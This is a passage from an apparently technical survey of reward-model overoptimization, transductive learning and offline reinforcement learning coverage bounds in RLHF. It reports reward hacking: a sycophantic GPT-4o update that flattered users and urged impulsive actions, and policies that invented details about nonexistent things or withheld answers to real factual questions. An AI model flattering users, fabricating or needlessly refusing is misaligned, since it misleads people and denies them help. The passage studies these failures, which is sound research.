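Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize more. Independent Gaussian errors can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that had moved outside the proxy's training data. Their setup leaves out a second source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

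### Newer measurements

The 2022 experiments did not pin down how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

More optimization therefore helps until K reaches about log M, after which further optimization risks exploiting errors in the learned reward. The team tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, each proxy's highest achievable gold score closely followed the predicted curve. Under this law, 500 times as many comparisons raise that score by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fit the smallest proxy's results almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence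 for the exact formula. The theory also assumes that comparing some responses reveals nothing about the quality of others, so it describes what judgments can achieve without extrapolating between responses.

Other recent experiments show the same rise and fall in several kinds of system. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that best-of-n accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), policies needed no more than 200 steps to overoptimize a proxy that predicted only numerical scores, even after each update to the proxy.

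In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions, using a language model to judge its answers against a written list of criteria for each prompt. They regularly had a stronger judge grade the policy's answers to a separate, harder set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A stronger judge can be wrong too, but as the team points out, a constant bias would shift all its scores by the same amount and would not make them decline.

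When questions have an answer key, checking a model's answers doesn't require a second judge. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model tested on 320 held-out questions before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers also got longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon.

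True quality does not always fall when a policy is optimized against a learned reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both reward models had learned from the same pool of comparisons and were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. Between 41% and 66% of the policies' gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score leveled off instead of collapsing, which the team attributes to the KL penalty.

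Training against the two reward models gave the policies nearly opposite habits. The team asked the policies about some 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Before reinforcement learning, the policies invented details 83% and 95% of the time. Training against the Qwen-based reward model, which favored confident specifics, raised this to 97% and 100%. Training against the Llama-based one cut it to 17% and 30%, but those policies also left 67% and 98% of real factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal either habit. The policies went along with users' wrong suggestions about as often as before, apparently because neither reward model gave extra reward for it.

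### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a commercial product is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

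The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' response.

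Some of this fits the mechanism. A thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong, so the ratings are a useful proxy, and training on them probably amplified answers that earned approval by being agreeable. The location of the error fits less well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy's scores diverge from those of the judge it learned from, so asking that judge again exposes the problem. When OpenAI asked users again in the trial, they favored the update. At least part of the error was therefore in what people rewarded, and a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have had the same error.

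OpenAI had also changed the mix of rewards instead of just optimizing an old one harder, and had changed the model's memory and training data in the same update. Its account doesn't compare reward with an independent measure of quality during training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from a reward model's mistakes and how much came from correctly predicting what users would approve of.

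## Transductive learning: valuing only the cases at hand

A reward model scores every output a policy could write, and optimizing a policy against those scores favors outputs that are scored too high. But a system that has to pick one of 1,000 known answers only needs to estimate values for those answers, and could leave all other outputs unscored.

The general idea is older than RLHF. In *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, Vapnik (2006) advises problem solvers, "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". More specifically, he advises against estimating the whole distribution of the data when you need a function, estimating the function when you need its values at a few known points, and estimating predictive values when you need to act well. His reason for the last is that a good strategy does not necessarily rest on good predictions.

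*Inductive learning*, such as fitting a reward model, uses labeled examples to learn a general rule to apply to any later case. *Transductive learning* predicts labels only for a known, fixed set of unlabeled cases.

Vapnik attributes the advantage of transduction to having only finitely many possibilities to choose from, because rules that agree on every case in a finite set count as the same rule. One method based on this idea chooses the labeling that separates the two classes by the widest gap, measured over labeled and unlabeled points together. In a 2001 contest to predict which molecules would be biologically active, with 1,909 labeled molecules and 634 to predict, the winning entry got 68.1% right. An inductive version of the wide-gap method got 74.5%, and the transductive version got 82.3%. In a text classification task, transduction cut the error rate from 30% to 15%.

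These successes were reported by the method's inventor, who also notes that the best labeling is hard to compute. Rewards are usually numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, but the idea extends to numbers too. *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* (Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston, 1999) reports that estimating a function's values directly at the test points can be more accurate than fitting the function first.

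### The formal setting

Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*, set out the standard definition. There is a fixed population of N points, each with a true label. Someone draws m of them at random and reveals their labels. The learner sees the other u = N − m points without labels and has to label them. Its error is the share it gets wrong:

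$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{u} \sum_{i=m+1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i \neq y_i\}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted label and $y_i$ the true one. Only the choice of which points get labels is random. Their example is a collection of 1,000 hours of recorded speech. Somebody wants to find every mention of a certain person but can label only a small part of the collection.

In another version, the labels arrive one at a time. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, describe it as a game against an adversary, an imaginary opponent who represents the worst case. The adversary fixes a list of n points and shows it to the learner. The learner predicts the first label, sees the true one, and moves on to the next point. The adversary may choose each label after seeing the prediction, as long as some rule in an agreed family fits all the labels so far. An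 airport faces a similar problem when it knows the flight schedule in advance and has to predict each day whether passport control will need extra officers.

### Nine mistakes or a thousand

Suppose a robot hands cups of tea to a person who accepts only speeds up to some limit, which the robot doesn't know. Before each cup, the robot predicts whether the person will accept the planned speed, and afterwards it finds out.

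If the robot has a list of the 1,000 speeds it will use, it can treat any two limits between the same neighboring speeds as equivalent, because they give the same answers for every speed on the list. Only 1,001 patterns of answers are possible, since the limit can lie below all the speeds, above them all, or in one of the 999 gaps between them.

For each speed, the robot counts how many of the remaining patterns accept it and how many reject it, and predicts the majority answer. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining patterns were wrong too, and the robot discards them. After one mistake at most 500 are left, then 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and finally 1. The last pattern must be the right one, so the robot makes at most nine mistakes in 1,000 rounds.

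The adversary can force all nine by listing the middle speed first, then the speeds a quarter and three quarters of the way along, then the eighths, and so on. Whatever the robot predicts, each of the first nine batches contains a speed that the earlier answers don't settle.

Now suppose the robot learns each speed only when its turn comes. The adversary starts with 0.5 meters per second and always makes the person's answer the opposite of the robot's prediction. If the person accepts that speed, the next is 0.75, and if not, 0.25. Every later speed lies between the fastest accepted one and the slowest rejected one, where either answer is still possible. The robot can be wrong 1,000 times in 1,000 rounds, even though all the answers are consistent with a single speed limit.

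The robot's advantage comes from seeing the list. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) considers a game where the adversary fixes the points at the start but keeps them hidden. The learner gains essentially nothing from their being fixed, because an adversary who knows the learner's method can work out its predictions in advance and choose the points accordingly.

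The person still judges all 1,000 speeds in this game, so the bound limits the number of wrong guesses but not the number of judgments. A robot free to choose its own questions could find the right pattern with ten judgments. The bound also requires the judgments to fit one speed limit exactly. Hanneke and colleagues show that when they don't, the learner's extra mistakes, compared with the best single speed limit, can grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is about 32, before constant and logarithmic factors. This version is closer to human feedback, since people who judge the same answers often disagree.

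### How much it helps to see the points

The robot's nine mistakes are an example of a general pattern. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for any family of yes-or-no rules, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a known list of n points grows in one of only three ways (a *trichotomy*).

| Family of rules | Mistakes on n known points | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite VC dimension | n | Any pattern of acceptance is possible |
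| Finite VC dimension, infinite Littlestone dimension | Proportional to log n | The person accepts every speed up to a limit |
| Finite Littlestone dimension | No more than a constant | The person accepts exactly one speed |

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. It is 1 for speed limits, because a limit can accept or reject any single speed, but no limit accepts the faster of two speeds and rejects the slower. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner does *not* see the points in advance. It is unbounded for speed limits. The theorem extends to any finite number of labels, with a suitable replacement for the VC dimension.

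Seeing the list therefore prevents many mistakes with speed limits, but it doesn't help when any pattern is possible. If people's judgments of 1,000 answers had no regularity, a learner would make as many mistakes whether or not it knew which 1,000 answers they were.

When the Littlestone dimension is a finite number d, the theorem leaves open how far below d the constant can fall. That question remained open for 30 years. By 2023, researchers knew that seeing the points in advance could not reduce d mistakes below about log d, and they had examples where it reduced them to two-thirds of d. Chase and colleagues settled the question by proving that an adversary can still force on the order of √d mistakes for every family, and no more than that for some families. If an adversary could force 10,000 mistakes on a learner that had not seen the points, it can still force on the order of 100 on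 a learner that has.

The proof of the lower bound starts with $2^d$ rules. The adversary contradicts the learner only when at least a share $2^{-\sqrt{d}}$ of the remaining rules allows it, and otherwise gives the majority label. Each contradiction leaves at least that share of the rules, so it takes about $\sqrt{d}$ contradictions to get from $2^d$ rules to one. The list is built so that the other rounds don't eliminate enough rules to change this.

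Chase and colleagues show that √d is sometimes enough by using the fact that the same information can be easy or hard to guess, depending on how it is written. The number 53 in binary is 110101, and an adversary can make a learner guess all six digits wrong. The same number can also be written as a string of 64 digits that are all 0 except for a single 1. A learner who always guesses 0 then makes only one mistake and still learns the number. In the family of rules that Chase and colleagues construct, most labels are almost always 0, with rare 1s in different places for each rule. An adversary who has to commit to a list in advance must include many of these easy points, and their labels gradually reveal the rule.

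This family was constructed to prove a theorem and uses roughly $2^d$ points. No one knows whether any efficient algorithm can keep mistakes to √d.

### When seeing the points doesn't help

The definition with randomly labeled points gives a much less encouraging answer. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz prove that for any transductive method and any family with VC dimension d, some population exists on which the expected error is at least

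$$\frac{d-1}{16m}$$

where m is the number of labeled points. (This holds when d is at least 2, m is at least 9 and at least d − 1, and there are no more labeled points than unlabeled ones.) With a VC dimension of 17 and 100 labeled points, the expected error is at least 1%. Halving this minimum takes twice as many labels. Existing methods that never look at the unlabeled points come within a constant or logarithmic factor of the same limit, so in the worst case seeing those points gains a learner little or nothing.

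The proof uses a population of d distinct points, each repeated some number of times, with labels set by independent coin flips. If a point is missing from the labeled sample, its label is unrelated to anything the learner has seen, so knowing that the point will be tested doesn't help the learner predict its label. The CoinRun agent was in a similar position. A list of the new levels, with the coin in random places, would have shown that "get the coin" and "go right" would call for different behavior, but not which one earned the reward.

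This is consistent with the result for speed limits. There, the harm came from an adversary who chose each new point in response to the learner's guesses, and fixing a visible list prevented that. When a random draw decides which points get labels, there is no such adversary for a fixed list to constrain.

The theorem concerns the worst-case population, so it is also compatible with Vapnik's successes. In many real collections, points with the same label cluster together, and unlabeled points help by showing where the clusters are. Whether a pool of unjudged answers helps a system value those answers therefore depends on whether answers of similar value resemble each other in a way the system can measure.

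### Valuing a pool of candidates

To apply this to rewards, a developer fixes a pool of candidate outputs, has people judge a random part of it, infers values for the rest, and chooses only from the pool. Vapnik describes a closely related problem called *transductive selection*. Given examples of effective and ineffective drugs and a list of new candidates, the task is to find the few candidates most likely to work. This should be easier than labeling the whole list, because the borderline candidates are the hardest to label and can be left undecided. In 2006 Vapnik thought that methods for this had yet to be developed.

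When an objective values only the outputs in a pool, a policy can't earn a high score by inventing a new one. This completely rules out one route to reward hacking, but it leaves the objective under-specified outside the pool.

In *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph*, Qu, Cao and colleagues (2024) built such a system for *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy on recorded behavior without letting it try anything new. The recording is the pool, and each item in it pairs a situation with the action a simulated robot took. Only some items have a reward.

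The system treats every item as a node in a network and connects each node to the others with weights that add up to 1, giving more similar items larger weights. To measure similarity, it splits situations and actions into parts, such as joint angles, height and speed, and learns how much each part matters. It does this by predicting each labeled item's reward from the other labeled items and adjusting the measure until the predictions fit the labels.

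The rewards then spread through the network. Every unlabeled item takes the weighted average of the rewards of all other items, including unlabeled ones whose values are themselves estimates, and the calculation repeats until nothing changes. If $R_L$ holds the known rewards and $R_U$ the unknown ones, the end result satisfies

$$R_U = W_{UU} R_U + W_{UL} R_L$$

where $W_{UU}$ contains the weights between unlabeled items and $W_{UL}$ those from labeled to unlabeled items.

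Suppose four items are in a row, and the left end has a known reward of 0 and the right end a known reward of 1. Each middle item's reward is the average of its two neighbors' rewards. The left middle item's reward is therefore half the right one's, and the right one's is 0.5 plus half the left one's. The only solution is 1/3 for the left middle item and 2/3 for the right.

Since every inferred reward is an average of known rewards, none can exceed the highest known reward. (The paper argues that they can, but its demonstration varies two parts of the formula independently, which is impossible when the weights sum to 1.) An ordinary reward model can score an unfamiliar answer far above every judged one, but this method can't, even if the answer really is better than anything people had seen.

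Qu and colleagues tested the method on 41 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems such as hammering a nail and opening a drawer. Each recording contained one or two million items, of which 10% to 20% had rewards. The team inferred the missing rewards, then trained a policy on the completed recording with a standard offline algorithm. These policies scored highest on 36 of the 41 tasks. Some leads were large, such as 4,128 against 592 for the best alternative on a task of pulling an object with a stick. Others were far smaller than the variation between runs, such as 4,715 against 4,702 for opening a faucet. The method also scored highest on five tasks from a second collection, which included running and swimming.

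The experiment is weaker evidence about human judgments than the paper's introduction suggests. The known rewards came from the simulator, so they contained no human error, and there were at least 100,000 of them per task. The method was compared mainly with imitating all the recorded behavior, good and bad, and with two methods that initially gave unlabeled items a reward of zero. No comparison used an ordinary reward model fitted only to the labeled items, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from transduction.

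The results depend heavily on the measure of similarity. The score on the hammer task fell from 4,532 to 1,034 when the team treated each situation and each action as a single block instead of splitting them into parts. The learned measure is a general rule, fitted to labeled items and then applied to unlabeled ones, so the transductive method still involves some induction. The method also assumes that nearby items have similar rewards. This is plausible for a robot arm that is a centimeter further to the left, but much less safe for text, where two medical answers may differ only in the position of a decimal point.

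### From a fixed pool to a trained policy

The mathematical guarantees require the finite pool of points to be fixed before anyone labels them, and in the standard definition the labeled points must be a random sample of that pool. RLHF usually breaks both conditions. A policy trained on the inferred values generates new outputs that depend on those values, so the pool isn't fixed before labeling. The judged data also often come from earlier policies, so they aren't a random sample of the current policy's outputs.

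A policy under training is somewhat like the adversary who picks each speed after hearing the last answer. Suppose the tea robot has correct values for all 1,000 speeds on its list, and then gets a reward for finishing sooner. It will try speeds just above the fastest one the person accepted, or far above anything on the list, and the pool has no values for these. The developer can forbid them, which means the robot can never do better than the best speed in the pool, or infer their values from the judged speeds, which is induction again.

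One compromise is to work in rounds. The developer freezes the policy, has it write a pool of candidates, asks humans to judge a random sample, infers the remaining judgments, trains on the result and starts over. Each round can then satisfy the conditions for its own pool. But the guarantee no longer applies once the policy changes, and every round takes more human time.

Qu and colleagues also trained a policy, and the simulator put it in situations that were not in the recording. Its good scores are evidence that values inferred for a pool can be useful outside it, but no transductive theorem covers those scores.

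Choosing from the pool causes a different problem, even if the pool never changes. The theorems limit the average error, but a system that picks one candidate depends on the error in that candidate. A 1% error over 1,000 candidates allows ten wrong values. If 20 candidates are acceptable and all ten errors are bad candidates marked as acceptable, a third of the 30 marked candidates are bad. If the system ranks candidates by value and the ten errors are large overestimates, the top ten choices could all be wrong. An average-error guarantee covers the top choice only if it rules out even one error, which for 1,000 candidates means an average error below 0.1%.

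That standard can be impossible to meet. Multiplying Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz's lower bound by the number of unjudged candidates gives a lower bound on the expected number of wrong values in the worst case. If people judge no more than half of the pool, that number is at least (d − 1)/16, where d is the VC dimension of the family of rules. When d is 17, this means at least one expected wrong value, even after people have judged half of the candidates.

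Checking the candidates a system marks as acceptable takes much less work than avoiding every error. If the system has marked more than ten and at most ten of its values are wrong, a person who goes down the list will reject no more than ten before finding a good one. There is no such limit for a policy that keeps learning, because it can produce new mistakes as fast as people reject the old ones. But checking requires a person who can recognize a bad candidate.

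A fixed pool of candidates suits some uses much better than others. A company choosing which of 5,000 existing molecules to test knows its candidates in advance, and so does an archive labeling its own recordings. A chatbot doesn't know tomorrow's prompts. It can write 1,000 answers to a new prompt and choose the best, as best-of-n sampling does, but normally nobody has judged any of them, so their values have to be inferred from judgments of answers to other prompts. Having a fixed pool doesn't make that inference any safer.

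### Extrapolating by comparison

The method in *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) also has "transductive" in its name, but it is designed to predict new cases outside the range of the training data. Its only link to transductive learning is that it predicts each case by comparing it with particular labeled examples. It does not assume that the learner knows the test points in advance.

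Suppose the training data cover inputs from 20 to 40 and the system has to predict the value at 50. It picks a training point as an *anchor*, say 35, and describes the new point as the anchor plus a difference of 15. Both parts are familiar. The system has seen the input 35, and it has seen differences of 15, for example between 22 and 37. Only the combination is new. *Bilinear transduction* learns one function of the difference, f, and one of the anchor, g. Each returns a list of p numbers, and the prediction multiplies them in pairs and adds up the results:

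$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} f_i(x - x') \, g_i(x')$$

where x is the new input and x' is the anchor.

This works only if the true function has the same form with a small p, a property known as *low rank*. A sine wave has it, because

$$\sin(x' + \Delta) = \sin x' \cos \Delta + \cos x' \sin \Delta$$

needs just two products. A small table shows why the form allows extrapolation. If every row is a multiple of every other, and the first row contains 2 and 4 while the second begins with 3, the missing entry must be 6. Rows correspond to differences here and columns to anchors, and the training data fill in enough of the table to determine the rest.

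Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the error under three conditions. The true function must have the low-rank form. The training data must cover enough combinations of differences and anchors, with a number κ describing how thinly they do so. And the known part of the table must vary in enough independent ways, which a number σ measures. If the training error is small enough to begin with, the average squared error on the new cases is then at most the training error multiplied by

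$$\kappa^2 \left(1 + 64 \frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

where M is the largest value that the function takes. With κ = 3 and M = σ = 1, the factor is 585. The theorem therefore guarantees good extrapolation only from a very accurate fit.

In the team's experiments, the method did far better than the theorem guarantees. The table gives the average error on cases outside the training range, in each task's own units.

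| Task | Ordinary neural network | Comparison with an anchor, no bilinear form | Bilinear transduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding where to grasp bottles, mugs and teapots | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Reaching a new position | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Pushing an object to a new position | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Striking a ball of a new mass | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Moving a ball with a robotic hand | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

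As the middle column shows, comparing new cases with old ones helped little or not at all until the team also imposed the bilinear form, so most of the improvement came from the assumption about structure. On the reaching task, where a simpler assumption was right, a linear model did just as well, with the same error of 0.007.

The method can extrapolate only a limited distance. If training inputs run from 20 to 40, the largest difference between two of them is 20, so it cannot predict past 60 from any anchor. The team found that predictions were accurate only up to about one width of the training data beyond its edge. If no anchor gives a difference seen in training, the algorithm has no basis for a prediction, and a designer could have it abstain.

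Inside that range, the method handled periodic functions well and polynomials poorly. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute this to the symmetries of periodic functions, which produce low rank. But a low-degree polynomial also splits into a few products, so a trained network may not find the right structure even when the function has it.

*Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applies bilinear transduction to offline reinforcement learning and interprets the method as a case of handling new combinations of familiar parts. Using it to score a language model's answers would be harder, because it requires subtracting one case from another so that equal differences mean the same thing. This is easy for positions and masses, but it is unclear what the difference between two essays would be. Netanyahu and colleagues list finding a suitable way to subtract complex data as an open problem.

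The structural assumption is also hardest to check beyond the examples people judged, where it matters most. If longer answers stop being better only past the lengths that people judged, a low-rank function can still fit every judgment perfectly. Bilinear transduction would then continue the upward trend as far as its anchors reach, and we couldn't detect the mistake by checking its predictions against the judgments.

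## Coverage: what offline reinforcement learning proves about unjudged actions

The theory of offline reinforcement learning applies to trained policies, unlike the transductive theorems. The developer has to choose a policy using only a fixed set of records, each with a situation, an action and some feedback. RLHF is offline whenever people finish judging before the policy starts training. How good the resulting policy can be depends largely on *coverage*, meaning how well the records represent what a policy would do.

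### Measuring coverage

The usual measure is the *concentrability coefficient*. For a policy π, let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be how often the policy meets situation s and takes action a, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be how often the source of the data produces that pair. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Suppose a policy takes an action half the time, and 5% of the records contain it. The ratio for that action is 10, and the coefficient is also 10 if no other ratio is larger. A coefficient of 1 means that each action appears in the data as often as the policy takes it. If the policy ever takes an action that the data never contain, the coefficient is infinite.

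Some theorems require a low coefficient for every possible policy, a condition called *all-policy coverage*. Language models can't come close to meeting it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows about $10^{47}$ answers that are ten tokens long. However the developer collects the data, at least one of these answers makes up no more than one part in $10^{47}$ of it, and a policy that always gave that answer would have a coefficient of at least $10^{47}$. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that spreading the data evenly doesn't help, because the coefficient then grows with the number of situations.

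*Single-policy coverage* requires a low coefficient for only one good policy. Che gives the example of self-driving cars, whose training data usually come from human drivers and cover what those drivers do. The data don't have to come from a good policy, though. A policy that picks at random among ten actions may do badly on average, but the best action still makes up a tenth of the records, so the policy of always taking that action has a coefficient of 10.

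### One lucky result

A developer who simply trusts the averages in the data can still choose badly when the data cover the best policy well. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example that has only one situation. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.25. Suppose the data contain 1,000 records, with 990 of the best action and one each of ten other actions.

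These data are excellent by the usual measure, with a coefficient of about 1.01, because the best action makes up 99% of them. But there is a $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%, chance that at least one of the ten rare actions gave a reward of 1 on its only try, and so has an estimated value of 1. A *greedy* rule, which takes the action with the highest estimated value, then picks that action over the best one and gets an average reward of 0.25 instead of 0.5. This is the winner's curse again, but the error comes from luck instead of a flawed reward model.

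More data would fix this case, because with 100 tries of each rare action, an average above 0.5 would be extremely unlikely. But Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any number of records from 500 up, there is a problem on which the greedy rule does badly, even though the best action supplies about 91% of the data. Their proof lets the number of actions grow as the cube of the number of records, so a problem with 500 records has 125 million actions. Nearly every rare action in the data then appears only once, and about half of those look better than the best action. The construction is artificial, but a language model has far more than 125 million possible answers, and a long answer rarely appears twice in the data.

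### Choosing by the lowest plausible value

A pessimistic rule ranks actions by a *lower confidence bound*, which is the average reward minus a penalty that shrinks as the number of tries grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues use

$$\hat{r}(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where $\hat{r}(a)$ is the action's average reward, N(a) is its number of tries, K is the number of actions and δ is the failure level. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true values of all K actions lie within one penalty of their averages with probability at least 1 − δ. With 11 actions and a failure level of 1%, the example gives these bounds:

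| Action | Tries | Average reward | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best action | 990 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Rare action that paid 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.96 |
| Rare action that paid 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.96 | −1.96 |

Rewards can't be negative, so a bound below zero only means that a single try provides very little information. The pessimistic rule picks the best action. A rarely tried action with a perfect record would need 13 successes to overtake the best action, and an action worth 0.25 would achieve that in about one of every 67 million sets of 13 tries.

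The general guarantee has a short proof. Assume that every true value lies within its penalty of the estimate. The chosen action is then worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound because the rule picks the highest. The best action's lower bound is at most twice its penalty below its true value. So the loss is at most twice the best action's penalty, or 0.12 in the example, no matter how poorly the data cover the other actions. For a greedy rule, the same argument limits the loss to the best action's penalty plus the chosen action's penalty, which can be 1.96 here. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, find the same contrast for policies based on fitted reward models. Their guarantee for greedy choice depends on coverage of all policies, while the one for pessimism depends only on coverage of the best policy. They note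 that pessimism is harder to implement.

If the best policy has a coefficient of $C^*$, the best action gets about $N/C^*$ of the N records. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, given enough records, the loss is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C^* \log(2K/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Halving this limit takes four times as many records, and a coefficient ten times as high takes ten times as many. The developer doesn't need to know the coefficient to use the rule.

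No other method can improve much on this square-root rate when the coefficient is 2 or more. Suppose that one action is worth 0.5, and another, which appears in 100 of 10,000 records, gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.45 or 0.55, and 0 otherwise. The average of those 100 rewards falls on the wrong side of 0.5 about one time in six, and no other way of using the records lowers that error rate. With four times the data, a gap half as large is just as hard to detect. Rashidinejad and colleagues use this argument to prove a matching lower bound on the loss, of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$.

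The guarantee doesn't protect against missing a better action that rarely appears in the data. Suppose one of the ten rare actions gives a reward of 1 every time. Its single record looks the same as a lucky one, so the pessimistic rule rejects it and loses 0.5 on every choice. An action that makes up one record in 1,000 has a coefficient of 1,000, so the formula limits the loss only to 5.5, which is useless when no loss can exceed 1. Greedy choice would rate this action highly, but it would rate every rare action with a lucky record just as highly.

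### When the right action never appeared

With many situations, the records may contain the right action for some of them and not for others. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that with S situations, pessimism loses on average at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors, and that in the worst case no method does better. The square root is the cost of telling good actions from bad ones, and it disappears if the best policy produced all the data. The S/N term comes from *missing mass*, meaning situations for which the records never contain the right action. It remains even when a flawless expert supplies every record.

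Suppose an expert produces 10,000 records, and 1,000 rare situations each arise once in 10,000 cases. About 37% of those situations will be absent from the records, so the policy will have no example to follow in about 3.7% of the cases it meets. Situations that are much more common will almost always appear in the records, and those that are much rarer will hardly ever come up when the policy is used. As the number of records, N, grows, the situations that contribute most to the worst-case loss become rarer, and that loss falls only in proportion to 1/N.

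Lower confidence bounds can't help choose an action in a situation that is absent from the records. The algorithm gives every untried action an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, so all the actions tie at −1 and it picks one by an arbitrary tie-break. Pessimism removes the false confidence in untried actions, but the objective still doesn't specify which one to choose.

Copying the most common action works very well in a single situation if the best action makes up more than half of the records, but it can fail when there are many situations. With one situation, the chance of error shrinks exponentially as records accumulate, which is faster than the rate guaranteed for pessimism. With many situations and a coefficient of 1.1, about 91% of the records can contain the right action while a wrong one is slightly more common in a tenth of the situations. A policy that copies the most common action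 stays wrong in those situations however much such data it gets, whereas the pessimistic rule's loss still goes to zero.

If each prompt counts as a separate situation, these bounds give almost no guarantee for a chatbot, because most future prompts will be new. Any useful guarantee requires assuming some connection between the answers people judged and the ones they didn't.

### Human comparisons

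The records so far contained numerical rewards, but people usually give comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a similar separation between greedy and pessimistic choice for comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

The proof uses four actions, which might be four answers to one question. Suppose an answer can contain a joke, a summary, both, or neither. A joke lowers the answer's true score by 1, and a summary raises it by 0.1. The developer collects n comparisons.

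| Answer | True score | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joke and summary | −0.9 | n − 1, all against the joke alone |
| Joke alone | −1.0 | n − 1 against joke and summary, 1 against the plain answer |
| Plain | 0 | 1, against the joke alone |
| Summary alone | 0.1 | None |

The n − 1 comparisons give no information about jokes, since both answers contain one. All of that information comes from the one remaining comparison, where the person picks the joke 27% of the time if the true gap is 1. When that happens, the fitted reward model rates jokes as good, and a greedy policy tells one. The policy then loses at least 1 point compared with the best answer, so its average loss is at least 0.27. Zhu and colleagues state a looser bound, an average loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. A million more comparisons of the kind the developer already has won't help, because they all concern summaries.

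A pessimistic policy scores each answer relative to the plain one and subtracts a penalty for what the comparisons leave uncertain. As comparisons accumulate, the penalty on summaries shrinks, but the penalty on jokes stays large. Once the summary penalty drops below about 0.1, the policy picks the summary alone, which is the best answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ on this problem. They also prove pessimism achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant, across a broad family of problems with good coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives another coverage-dependent lower bound on the error of methods that use only preferences collected in advance.

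Zhu and colleagues link the failure of greedy choice to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Their theorem shows that a policy can get worse even when the reward model fits the judgments as well as possible. But the greedy policy in the theorem is chosen without the penalty that ordinary RLHF places on distance from the reference policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty in the objective, greedy use of the estimates works if the data cover a single policy. Zhu and colleagues' theorem is therefore evidence against optimizing a fitted reward without restriction, but not against RLHF as developers practice it.

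### Coverage of features instead of outputs

The best answer in that example had good coverage even though nobody judged it, because the many comparisons of jokes with and without a summary had already measured how much a summary adds. This assumes that the score is a weighted sum of *features*, or measurable properties of an answer, so that a summary adds as much to a plain answer as to a joke.

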